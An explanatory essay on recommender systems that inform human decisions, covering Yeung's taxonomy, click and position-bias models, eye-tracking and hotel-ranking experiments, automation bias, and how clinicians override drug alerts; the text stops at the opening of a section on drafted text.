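# Recommender systems that leave the decision to a human: how prompts and rankings shape what people decide

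## What does it mean to recommend while a human decides?

In the broad sense, a recommender system is any system that ranks, scores, flags or suggests while a person keeps the power to decide. Most people know the term in a narrower, commercial sense. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, applies it to the software with which platform companies select the media, products and services that each user sees. Other recommender systems inform decisions about someone else, as when a judge reads a risk score before ruling on bail, a doctor gets an alert about a prescription, or a recruiter works from a shortlist. Officially the software decides nothing in any of these cases, but how much it determines in practice depends on what people do with its output.

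Suppose a benefits officer has 400 files in her queue, each for a household that receives housing support. A program has ranked the files by its estimate of the chance that the household gets more than the rules allow. She can examine about 40 files a week. She may open any of them in any order, and only she can reduce a payment or leave it as it is. So she has formal authority over all 400 cases, meaning the recognised power to make or change the decision, whoever or whatever shaped it.

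The program can still influence what she decides. She will probably start at the top of the ranking, for lack of a better idea, and reach about place 40 by Friday. That place is then the cut-off, the rank beyond which nobody opens a file. The household at place 41 keeps its full payment for another week, whether or not it should, and nobody has considered its case. The ranking may also affect how she reads the 40 files she does open, because she knows they are at the top for a reason. Such influence can be so strong that the output settles the outcome in practice, even though the person could decide otherwise. This is called de facto determination, and nobody can tell from the office's rules whether it has happened there.

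### Guidance and automation

The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, separated systems that decide from systems that guide. On one side she put automated decision-making, from ticket machines to the credit software of the payday lender Wonga: the user types in some data and the machine issues a decision, with no further human involvement. On the other side she put "decision-guidance" processes, in which the individual makes the decision and the software offers suggestions meant to prompt the choice that its designer prefers. (A prompt in this sense is a suggestion, alert or pre-filled answer that a person sees. It has nothing to do with the instructions people type into a language model.)

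Yeung's account of how such suggestions work comes from *Nudge* (2008), by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. Choice architecture is the way options and information are arranged for a person making a choice. A nudge is any feature of that arrangement that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or changing the economic incentives much. For example, a cafeteria nudges its customers when it puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake but still lets them take the cake. Yeung argued that a list of results on a screen is also choice architecture.

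Search engines were Yeung's main example. A query brings up hundreds of thousands of pages, with paid listings at the top and the rest in order of computed relevance. The searcher can go through them all but will probably visit only those on the first page or two. Her other example was public enforcement, where "predictive policing" programs pick out the highest-risk individuals or other targets and officials set their inspection priorities accordingly. She presented both as the same technique for finding the few items worth attention in a very large population, which seems right, at least as a description of how they work.

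Yeung's wording fits the searcher better than the inspector, though, because she has the "targeted individual" making the decision. In an inspection, the software guides the inspector, but the target in the ordinary sense is the business owner who gets the visit, and the owner decides nothing. The households in the benefits queue are in the same position as the owner.

Guidance can be strong without compelling anyone. Yeung compared a speed hump with Google Maps navigation. A driver can take the hump at speed and put up with the jolt, and can also ignore a turn that Google Maps suggests. Unlike the hump, though, Google Maps updates its suggestion based on where the driver has gone, and this ability to adapt to the person is a large part of what worried Yeung about such systems.

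### Eight forms of algorithmic regulation

In *Algorithmic regulation*, Yeung (2018) includes recommender systems in a broader classification of decision-making systems that manage risk or alter behaviour in some domain by continually computing knowledge from data about it. Like other control systems, these systems set a standard, gather information, and act to bring behaviour into line. Yeung identifies two options for each of these three stages.

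- The standard can be fixed or adaptive. In the benefits office a fixed standard would be the income limit in the regulations. An adaptive one would be a threshold for suspicion that the program moves as new results come in.
- The monitoring can rest on historic data or on predictions from inferred data. The program looks for payments that already exceeded the limit, or estimates which households are likely to exceed it.
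- The response can be automatic execution or a recommender system. The program stops the payment itself, or it puts the file at the top of the officer's queue.

Three stages with two options each give eight forms, and four of them are recommender systems. Each of those four has a counterpart that executes automatically. The two can use the same standard, data and model and make the same mistakes through the first two stages, differing only in whether a person decides before the output affects the household. If the officer reduces every payment the program marks, her claimants fare about as well or badly as they would under automatic execution, apart from the delay.

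In a draft study on AI and responsibility for the Council of Europe (2018), Yeung observed that designers of many AI applications preserve human discretion "formally". The software offers a recommendation, and the user "retains formal decision-making authority". This may matter a good deal for who is responsible. If an officer has the authority to stop a payment, she is the obvious person to blame when one is wrongly stopped, even if nothing on her screen would have shown that the program had made a mistake.

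The same study cites a scale from the Royal Academy of Engineering (2009), which runs from controlled systems such as an ordinary car, through supervised and automatic ones, to autonomous systems that adapt and learn. The scale grades how much people take part in running the machine. The benefits program would count as at least automatic, since it sorts the files with no operator present. It is still a recommender system, because that depends on the last stage of Yeung's taxonomy, which concerns what happens to the output afterwards.

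The last stage does not always fit neatly into one of the two options. *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021), an introduction to a collection of articles on the concept, discusses a study by Bellanova and de Goede of security programs that search airline passenger records and bank-transfer data. These programs flag individuals for human officers to examine more closely. Bellanova and de Goede place flagging somewhere between a recommendation and an automatic sanction. The flag is advice to the officer, but it already inconveniences and worries the traveller, whatever the officer concludes. Likewise, a household at place 3 in the benefits queue may get a letter and an interview even if the officer finds nothing wrong.

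Some systems recommend nothing. Ulbricht and Yeung discuss two United Nations platforms, Haze Gazer and CycloMon, which map haze pollution and cyclones for people who have to respond to them. They put both outside algorithmic regulation as Yeung had defined it, because neither platform executes or suggests a decision. But they add that turning raw data into a map still determines what users see and how they are likely to understand the problem. A map of suspected overpayments by district would have the same effect in the benefits office.

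### What the person sees

Most systems give the person more direction than a map does. The form of that direction matters because each form leaves different things for the person to decide.

| Output | In the benefits office | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered set | 40 of the 400 files appear on the screen | Every decision on the 40; nothing on the other 360, unless the officer can search outside the set |
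| Ranking | All 400 files appear, in order of estimated risk | Where to start, where to stop, and every decision on a file |
| Score | The number 0.82 stands beside a name | What counts as a high number, and what to do about one |
| Label | The words "high risk" stand beside the name | What to do; somebody else has chosen where "high" begins |
| Alert | A warning interrupts the officer as she approves a payment | Whether to heed it, though she has to deal with it before going on |
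| Pre-filled answer | The box for "reduce payment" already has a tick in it | All the same options, but one takes no effort and the others take some |
| Drafted text | A decision letter is ready, with reasons | Every word in principle, starting from a selection of facts that she did not make |

The filtered set is the most restrictive of these, and the person deciding can't easily notice the restriction. *Algorithmic Regulation* (Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) cites the Serious Fraud Office, a British agency that investigates and prosecutes fraud, which had put 30 million documents through review software that could handle up to 600,000 a day. A team of barristers would have managed 3,000 a day, and so would have needed 10,000 days to read them all. If such software wrongly sets a document aside as irrelevant, nobody will find it by reading the rest, so the lawyers' freedom to look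 at any document helps very little.

A ranking comes close to a filter when people don't have time to read the whole list, even though it hides nothing and so looks like the mildest form of recommendation. Yeung reported that around 2015 the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300.

Scores leave more of the judgment to the officer than labels do, even when both come from the same model. If "high risk" begins at 0.80, households at 0.79 and 0.81 have nearly the same score but get different labels. Whoever set the line at 0.80 judged how many innocent households the office should bother to catch one overpayment. An officer who sees only the labels cannot revisit that judgment and may not know that anyone made it.

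Real systems mix these forms. The officer might see a ranked queue, a label beside each name and a box already ticked when she opens the file. An experiment on any one form is weak evidence about the combination.

### Choosing for oneself and deciding about others

A shopper who takes the first product on the list lives with the result, but when the officer follows the program, someone else does. Studies of shoppers and studies of officials therefore measure rather different things. There is usually no correct answer to which film or jacket a person should have picked, apart from what that person would have liked, so a researcher can show that a list changed the choice but will struggle to show that it made the choice worse. With enough effort, however, a researcher can establish whether a household got too much money, and so can count an officer's mistakes. Shoppers also tend to find out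 about their bad choices, while an officer who never opens the file ranked 350th may learn nothing about it.

Findings about how people use apps in their private lives may not apply to officials at work. Ulbricht and Yeung report a study by Festic of people using apps for news, recreation, shopping and socialising. These users did not follow algorithmic recommendations blindly, and some had strategies for coping with the risks they perceived, though only a few were aware of the risks. They were managing their own affairs at their own pace, so it would be a mistake to expect the same of an official with 40 files to get through and a supervisor who may ask why she departed from the program's recommendation.

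The law treats consumer services and benefits programs differently for a related reason. A consumer has, at least on paper, agreed to use the service and can leave it, so much of the legal argument is about information and consent. A claimant never agreed to the benefits program and cannot take her claim to a competing office. The legal question in her case is whether there was meaningful human review, which means that someone with the authority, information, time and competence to reach a different result actually reviewed the claim.

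Some people fall between the two groups. Uber drivers formally choose which of the app's suggestions to follow, and the company stresses their autonomy. But Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht, whose analysis Ulbricht and Yeung also summarise, found that ignoring the suggestions was almost impossible in practice, because the app measures what drivers do and they are under constant threat of exclusion from the platform.

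### Agreement, deference and error

Suppose every file in the benefits queue carries the program's recommendation either to reduce the payment or to leave it unchanged. The officer's final decision matches the recommendation in 34 of her 40 files, so the agreement rate is 85%. This rate counts every match, whatever the reason for it. The 6 final decisions that differ from the recommendation are called overrides.

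Deference is narrower than agreement, because it covers only the cases where a person follows the system's advice but would have decided otherwise without it. If the officer would have reached 30 of those 34 decisions on her own, she deferred in 4. The office's records show the 34 agreements and 6 disagreements but not the 4 deferrals, because nobody recorded what she would have done without the program. The 85% also leaves out the 360 files she didn't open, where the ranking may have mattered most.

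The officer often does well to follow the program when it draws on wage records she cannot see. Automation bias is giving automated output more weight than its reliability warrants. For example, the program's advice to reduce a payment may be wrong three times in ten, while she treats it as nearly always right. This bias can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on automated advice that is wrong, such as cutting the payment of a household that was entitled to all of it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as overlooking an obvious overpayment in a file she has open because the program recommended no change.

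Missing an overpayment in the file ranked 350th is also an error of omission, but it is hard to call it bias, because the officer had time for only 40 files and had to take them in some order. Training her to be more sceptical of the program might change what she does with the file ranked 12th, but it wouldn't help with the one ranked 350th, because she will never open it.

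## How does a ranking decide what gets looked at?

The officer leaves the file ranked 350th unopened because of its rank, whatever it contains. Researchers who study web search describe this with the examination model. In this model, the chance that a person chooses an item is the chance that she examines it at its rank, multiplied by the chance that she chooses it once she has examined it. Rank affects only the first chance, and the item's quality affects only the second.

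Suppose two items on a list are equally good, and 20% of the people who look at either one choose it. If 90% of people look at the item near the top and only 30% look at the one further down, 18% will choose the upper item (0.9 × 0.2) and 6% will choose the lower one (0.3 × 0.2). Someone who had only the record of choices would think the upper item was three times as good. For the lower item to be chosen as often as the upper one, 60% of the people who look at it would have to choose it. Even if all of them did, only 30% of people would choose it.

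Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, wrote the model for web pages as

P(click) = α × β

where α is the appeal of a page to someone who has looked at its entry in the list, and β is the chance that she looks at that position at all. It is tempting to estimate β by counting how often people click at each position over many searches. Chapelle and Zhang explained why this goes wrong. A search engine tends to put the best pages first, so the click rate in first place reflects both the place and the quality of the pages that usually occupy it. To separate the two, somebody has to observe the same item at different ranks.

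### People who stop reading

A person who finds what she wanted in the first item has little reason to read on. Under the examination model, however, the second item gets the same attention whether the one above it is excellent or useless.

The cascade model assumes that people read from the top, decide on each item as they come to it, and leave as soon as they choose one. The chance that a person chooses the third item is therefore the chance that she rejects the first, times the chance that she rejects the second, times the chance that the third appeals to her. If each item appeals to 20% of readers, then 20% choose the first, 16% the second and 12.8% the third. If the first item instead appeals to 80%, the second item's share falls from 16% to 4%, although its quality and position are unchanged.

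Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, compared four explanations of how rank affects clicks by altering the order of results on a major search engine and recording how the clicks changed. Two simple explanations did badly, one that some people click on whatever comes first and the other that attention fades with rank. The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks.

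The cascade model is still too strict. Under it, nobody clicks twice or gives up, but Chapelle and Zhang pointed out that real searchers do both. They also separated an entry's appeal from the value of the page it links to, since a searcher can't judge the page until she has clicked. In their version, she clicks if the entry attracts her, stops if the page satisfies her, and otherwise goes on to the next entry with a fixed probability. A probability of 0.9 best fitted logs of 58 million search sessions from the British market. At that rate, a searcher who finds nothing satisfying still reaches the tenth result 39% of the time. This figure is rough, because the model gives every searcher the same persistence, and Chapelle and Zhang discarded the 3% or so of sessions in which people clicked out of order.

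The officer in the benefits office goes on to the next file after finding an overpayment and stops at the end of the week, so the cascade model doesn't fit her. The examination model does, in its simplest form, where the chance that she examines a file is nearly 1 down to the cut-off and 0 below it.

### What eye trackers recorded

You can't tell from a record of clicks whether people saw a result and rejected it or never saw it. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) therefore recorded where Cornell undergraduates' eyes rested while they used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The students could start from any query they liked.

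The first phase produced usable recordings from 29 students. They looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. Their attention fell sharply after the sixth result, roughly where they had to scroll, and was fairly even from there to the tenth, so screen size mattered as well as rank. When students clicked on the first result, they had already looked at the second 57% of the time and at the fifth 9% of the time.

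In the second phase, the researchers changed the order of the results without telling the students. Of the 16 students with usable recordings, six saw Google's own order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page reversed. None of them suspected anything. Students with the reversed page looked further down, and the average rank of the results they clicked went from 2.66 to 4.03, so they were not following the list blindly.

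But they did lean towards the top. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) give a fuller account of the same experiment in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations in Web Search*. They compared clicks on the top two results with ratings from separate judges who did not know the results' order.

| Order on the page | Result the judges preferred | Clicks on the first only | Clicks on the second only |
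|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's own | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Students almost never passed over the better of the top two results when it was ranked first, but they often did when it was ranked second. Joachims and colleagues conjectured that the students trusted Google to have put the better result first. If so, the examination model needs a correction, because rank would affect the chance that a person chooses a result after seeing it, as well as the chance that they see it.

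Trust may not be the reason students clicked on the first result. They had often not yet looked at the second when they clicked, so some may have stopped at something that looked good enough. The sample is also small for a claim about trust. The counts come from 11 students answering ten questions each, and one student's habits could affect several of the clicks.

For *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) had 30 science undergraduates in Dublin answer 16 questions about computing with an imitation of Google that sometimes reversed the order of the results. Google's top result got 70% of first clicks when it was at the top of the list and 10% when it was at the bottom. The result Google ranked tenth got 2% in its usual place and 41% at the top. Another 14 students, who saw the results in random order, ranked them much as Google had, so when the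 list was reversed, the students in the main experiment were mostly passing over results that people recognised as better.

Keane and colleagues thought it more likely that people settle for the first satisfactory result than that they trust the search engine. They cited earlier work by O'Brien and Keane, who had found the same preference for top items in plain text lists. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Telling people that the ranking is unreliable might help if the cause is trust, but it would help much less if people stop at the first satisfactory result. In either case, a ranking retrained on these clicks would go wrong, because clicks due to an item's position would be counted as evidence of its merit.

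Extra effort doesn't fully make up for a bad order. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reported that students examined the results more closely when the ranking was worse but were still less successful. Five of the six researchers also worked on the Cornell experiment above, and they used the same three orders, so this isn't really independent confirmation. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank on web search*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) placed the result people needed at various positions on the page. The lower it was, the longer people searched and the less often they found it, especially when they were looking for a fact rather than a particular site.

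In April 2016, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski replicated the study with 25 German students, using the same three orders, and got rather different results, reported in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. Students who saw the reversed page spent an average of 37.6 seconds on it, against 16.5 seconds for those who saw Google's order. About half of their first clicks on the reversed page went to Google's top result, which was at the bottom, compared with 10% in Dublin. Position had more influence than relevance on what the students looked at, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked on.

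Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that people had learned to be careful, but note that most of their students were in library and information studies, where courses may well cover web searching. The students also rated the relevance of the results after finishing each task, and someone who has just clicked on a result may be inclined to rate it highly. The researchers count it as an advantage that the same people clicked on the results and rated them, but this could make relevance look more influential than it was. In all these experiments, the ranking affected what people looked at. How far people follow the order once they have looked seems to vary with who they are and what they are doing.

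### Hotels in random order

Students in a laboratory know they are being studied, and they lose very little if they make a bad click. Expedia, the travel site, ran an experiment on people looking for a hotel. Some saw hotels in the site's usual order of relevance, and others in random order. In random order, the hotel in first place is on average no better than the one in twentieth, so a difference in clicks must come from the position.

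*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016), a doctoral dissertation in economics, analysed 166,036 queries from this experiment over eight months. A higher place brought a hotel more clicks, but it made no difference to whether consumers who had clicked on the hotel booked it. Rank therefore affected the first chance in the examination model but not the second.

Among consumers who saw Expedia's usual order, however, a hotel's position seemed to affect both clicks and the bookings that followed. Ursu attributed the difference to Expedia's practice of placing the hotels that suit people best near the top. A researcher with data only from the usual order would have overestimated the effect of position.

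A low rank still hurts a hotel, because people have to find a hotel before they can book it, so fewer clicks mean fewer bookings. The finding about bookings is also a little less certain than the one about clicks. Although the hotels were placed in random order, consumers chose which ones to click on. Those who clicked on a hotel far down the list may have been unusually keen on it, which would raise the share who booked and might hide a real advantage for the hotels at the top.

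Ursu also asked why position affects clicks. People might assume that hotels high on the list are better, or they might find it tiresome to go further down. Expedia sometimes inserted an advertisement for an unnamed discounted hotel, which pushed the hotels below it down one position regardless of their quality, and those hotels then got fewer clicks. Ursu concluded that effort was the cause, and the published version of the work (2018) keeps that conclusion. It estimates the average effect of a position at $1.92, down from $2.64 in the dissertation. Earlier studies of hotel rankings, which did not use random order, had produced estimates as high as $35.

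An effect of that size can still help consumers a lot. In a simulation in the dissertation, ordering hotels by their estimated value to consumers produced an average benefit of $28.69, about a fifth of the purchase price, and at least 40% of it came from easier searching. But an online outlet can also use the order to raise its own revenue, as Greminger (2022) observed.

Researchers still draw on this experiment, partly because its data is good. *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026) bases its simulations on Expedia data released for a competition in 2013, in which about 30% of searches had a random order. As a result, much of what researchers know about position in online shopping comes from one company's hotel pages from more than a decade ago. Ursu expected rankings to matter more as people moved to phones, because people are less patient on phones.

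### Rankings and undecided voters

Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*, asked whether a search ranking could change votes. They ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the American experiments, people used an imitation search engine to read about the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Everyone could open the same web pages, but in a different order. One group saw the pages favourable to one candidate first, another saw the pages favourable to the rival first, and a control group saw a mixed order.

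Epstein and Robertson concluded that a biased search ranking could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. This percentage is the increase in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate, relative to the number before they searched. In the large American experiment the increase was 37.1%, so if 50 people in 100 supported the candidate at the start, about 69 did at the end. Many participants gave no sign of having noticed the bias.

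Epstein and Robertson repeated their experiment with two colleagues in 2017 and got a shift of 39.0%, close to the original result. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, though a replication by another group would be stronger evidence.

It is much less certain that this would happen in a real election. The American participants knew almost nothing about the Australian candidates, got all their information in one sitting from one source, and stated their preference straight afterwards. A voter in a real campaign has friends, television and a party she usually votes for. The Indian experiment was more realistic, because it tested eligible voters during the 2014 general election, and the shift there was smaller. But a campaign lasts for months, and small influences could add up over many searches. The experiments show that order alone can change what people think of candidates they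 don't know, but proving that a search engine has swung an election would also require evidence of what it showed voters and how they would otherwise have voted.

### One answer in place of a list

All of these experiments gave people a list of several items. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the list, and a chatbot may give a single answer with no list at all. In the examination model, an item's chance of being examined is then close to 1 if the answer includes it and close to 0 if it doesn't. A person can ask the chatbot for alternatives, but she has to think of asking, and she can't see the other options as she could in a list of ten.

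*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (Pew Research Center, 2025) examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits, so very few were checking the summary.

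Google didn't assign the summaries at random, however. It shows them for some queries more than others, and a person who asks a factual question may not need a link whether or not she gets a summary. So the summary probably doesn't account for all of the difference between 8% and 15%. A missed click also isn't necessarily a loss if the summary was right. But when a summary is wrong or partial, even fewer people now look at the pages that would correct it, though those pages are still on the screen.

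### Recruiters, officials and the cut-off

A recruiter who needs one competent person quickly may go down a list of 200 ranked applicants and stop at the first acceptable one, a pattern known as the cascade model. If she would accept 20% of applicants after reading their files, she has a 1.4% chance of reaching the person in 20th place, who may be as good as the one she hires, or better.

A recruiter who has to send the best ten of the 200 to interview may read the first 50 files and compare them. Her situation is then closer to the benefits officer's, because her time determines where she stops, rather than the quality of the applicants at the top. If the strongest applicant is in 60th place, she won't find out.

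Suppose an official has 1,000 files, of which 60 hold a real problem, and has time to open 100. A ranking tool puts 45 of the 60 in the top 100. This is a good tool by most standards, since 100 files picked at random would include six of the 60 on average.

If her judgment is perfect, she finds 45. The other 15 are among the 900 files she doesn't open, so she can't recover them by overriding the tool on any of the 100 she does open.

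Now suppose, more realistically, that she recognises 80% of the problems in the files she opens. She finds 36 problems and misses 24, nine because she misread the file and 15 because she never opened it. Training could recover at most the nine. An auditor who rechecked only the files she opened would conclude that she misses one problem in five, when the office as a whole misses two in five.

Improving the tool can therefore help as much as improving the officer. If a better version put 50 of the 60 problems in the top 100, the same officer, who recognises 80% of the problems in the files she opens, would find 40. To find 40 with the old version, she would have to recognise 89%.

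Opening more files also helps, but the returns diminish quickly. The 900 unopened files contain 15 problems, or one for every 60 files. The rate is probably higher just below the cut-off and lower near the bottom, so a manager with a fixed budget has a sound reason to leave the bottom of the list unopened. But the figure of 15 comes from the example, and a real manager wouldn't know it. If the tool were worse than she believed and 50 problems lay below the cut-off, she would see nothing unusual in her records unless the office also opened a sample of those files.

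The cut-off depends on how much time the officer has, so it moves when a colleague is ill. The ranking can also move it. If the tool tends to put complicated households first, and these take twice as long to examine, she gets through 50 files instead of 100. The household ranked 70th then goes unexamined because the files above it took longer.

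## How do scores, labels, alerts and pre-filled answers move a judgment?

A household can also lose out after the officer opens its file, if something on her screen leads her to misread it. The program may show a score, a label, an alert, a ticked box or a draft letter beside the evidence. These affect her in different ways, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

### Scores

Suppose the officer reads a file and puts the chance of an overpayment at 30%. Then she sees that the program's score is 70%, thinks again and settles on 50%. She has moved 20 of the 40 points that separated her from the program. Psychologists call this proportion the weight of advice:

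weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person first estimates 30%, sees a program's score of 70%, and then revises her estimate to 50%. The score's influence can be measured by dividing the change in her estimate by the gap between the score and her first estimate, which gives (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the score, and 1 means she adopted it. If she had reacted against the program and gone down to 20%, the value would be −0.25. If her first estimate had also been 70%, the formula would divide by zero and give no answer.

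Moving halfway toward advice can be reasonable, since the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research that puts the rational weight for advice at about 0.5 when it is well meant and independent of one's own view. People typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. They seem to give software more, and one study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an algorithm's help found a weight of 0.54.

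Anchoring can lead to the same number in a less reasonable way. It is the tendency for an initial figure to pull later estimates towards it, even if the figure is irrelevant. An officer who sees 70% before she reads the file may start from there, adjust downwards as she reads, and stop too soon. The weight of advice measures only how far her estimate moved, so it can't distinguish anchoring from a sensible compromise.

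Rosbach and colleagues gave 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, the routine task of estimating what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a real AI system on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. The AI was accurate on about half the images and well off on many of the others.

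With the AI's help, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Their assisted estimates gave roughly equal weight to their own earlier estimate (0.55) and the AI's (0.44). Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a version of the weight of advice limited to values between 0 and 1 rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

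Rosbach and colleagues also counted clear cases of automation bias. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so they checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone followed the AI to the correct side. Following the AI across the threshold therefore introduced slightly more errors than it corrected, although the assisted estimates were better on average.

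These 38 cases were split evenly, 19 with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure didn't make them more frequent. The errors were larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points against 19.4, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

These figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group did the second round without the AI. People often give different answers when they look at the same image twice. If the second answer is nearer the truth, it will usually be nearer a reasonably accurate AI's estimate too, even if they never saw that estimate. This could also explain part of the time-pressure result, since hurried first estimates were less accurate and left more room for improvement.

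### Labels

Designers of risk tools often turn the model's probability into a word before anyone sees it. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on risk assessment in criminal justice, describes a tool that might rate a defendant "medium" for reoffending, "low" for missing court and "high" for violence, and recommend a level of supervision. A developer might apply "high" to every probability from 0.50 to 0.99, depending on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

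Suppose the benefits program does this, and "medium" covers 0.30 to 0.49. Three households score 0.49, 0.51 and 0.97, so the officer sees "medium", "high" and "high". She knows from experience that about 38% of "medium" households and 65% of "high" ones have received too much. She will therefore treat the first two households as 27 points apart, although their scores differ by only 2, and the last two as equally likely to have been overpaid. Her reasoning is sound, and the labels affect her judgment by leaving out information, so training her to resist bias wouldn't help.

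The label "high risk" can also mislead, because it sounds like a reason to act but may only mean a higher risk than most. *Forks Over Knives* gives the example of a court where 4.9% of defendants fail to appear. A defendant twice as likely as average to miss court would still turn up about nine times in ten, but a judge who reads "high risk" may imagine something much worse. Showing the percentage solves only part of the problem. The same paper cites a study in which federal judges in New York attached different probabilities to the same legal standards of proof, and it warns that finer scales may make judges less consistent with one another.

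Some systems show people a category without a number. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people judged whether a set of 12 faces was more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They switched in 32.72% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. When there are only two possible answers, a person can keep their own or adopt the AI's, but cannot move partway.

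### Pre-filled answers

A pre-filled answer is a default, which takes effect if a person does nothing. The officer may leave the "reduce payment" box ticked because unticking it takes effort, because she doesn't notice it, or because she assumes the tick reflects what the office normally does.

Effort is the easiest of these to test because a researcher can add work without changing the suggested answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that did this with 2,784 online workers. The experiment is cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review of research on AI risks. The workers saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse-gas emissions. They were told the figure came from an AI and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors.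 Some workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one.

Workers who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. They were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%, but that gap disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences between the workers. The extra effort seems to have discouraged doubtful objections as well as good ones. Survey researchers have found that people similarly avoid an answer once they learn that it brings follow-up questions.

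Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the tool. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, far more than an office would tolerate. If a program is right 95% of the time, the officer has many more chances to reject a correct answer than a wrong one. Extra effort might raise her overall accuracy while letting more of the rare errors through. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure if each of those errors costs a household its rent money.

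Whether workers caught an error depended much more on how hard it was to recognise than on the typing. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those they had to understand the rules about which emissions count to recognise.

The workers had to choose "correct" or "incorrect" either way, so the experiment wasn't a pure test of defaults. A pre-ticked box might have a stronger effect, since accepting it takes no action. An office's rules can similarly make overriding take more effort than accepting, for instance by requiring written reasons only for overrides.

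### Alerts

Because alerts interrupt the officer, they might seem to be the most powerful device of all. In hospitals, however, doctors routinely dismiss them.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review of 23 studies of drug-safety warnings, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covered a year of drug-interaction warnings at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 warnings, or about 92%.

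Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for why clinicians override warnings. If one warning in twenty matters, a doctor who dismisses them all unread is right 19 times in 20 and finishes her work sooner. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding becomes a habit, so that clinicians miss the warnings that could prevent harm. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases among the causes.

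But a doctor who overrides a warning may still follow some of its advice. In Medina, the most common reason for an override was "Will Monitor as Recommended", at 33%, followed by a promise to adjust the dose as recommended, at 27.1%. So in about 60% of overrides, the doctor kept the drug but promised to follow other advice in the warning. Some doctors may have just chosen the most convenient reason. Even so, the override rate doesn't distinguish doctors who took the advice seriously from those who never read it.

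Many overrides are also good decisions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 warnings from 2009 to 2011. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate, even though the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure. No figure is typical, because the share of appropriate overrides for drug interactions ranged from 0% to 95% across the studies in the 2020 review.

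Doctors do heed some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings, or 63%. They accepted 40% when the patient had been given a drug of this type before and, on the study's counts, about 96% when the patient had not. Clinicians don't seem to have been responding out of habit. They probably reasoned that a patient who had tolerated such a drug before could tolerate it again, which may or may not have been right.

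Making an alert harder to dismiss doesn't guarantee that doctors will obey it. At the hospital studied in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed daily and hear the detailed reasons for a warning before they could override it. They still overrode 65.3% of warnings. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many they would have overridden with a single click.

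### Drafted text

Experiments on drafted text mostly concern opinions on public questions, where researchers can measure a person's view but can't mark it right or wrong.

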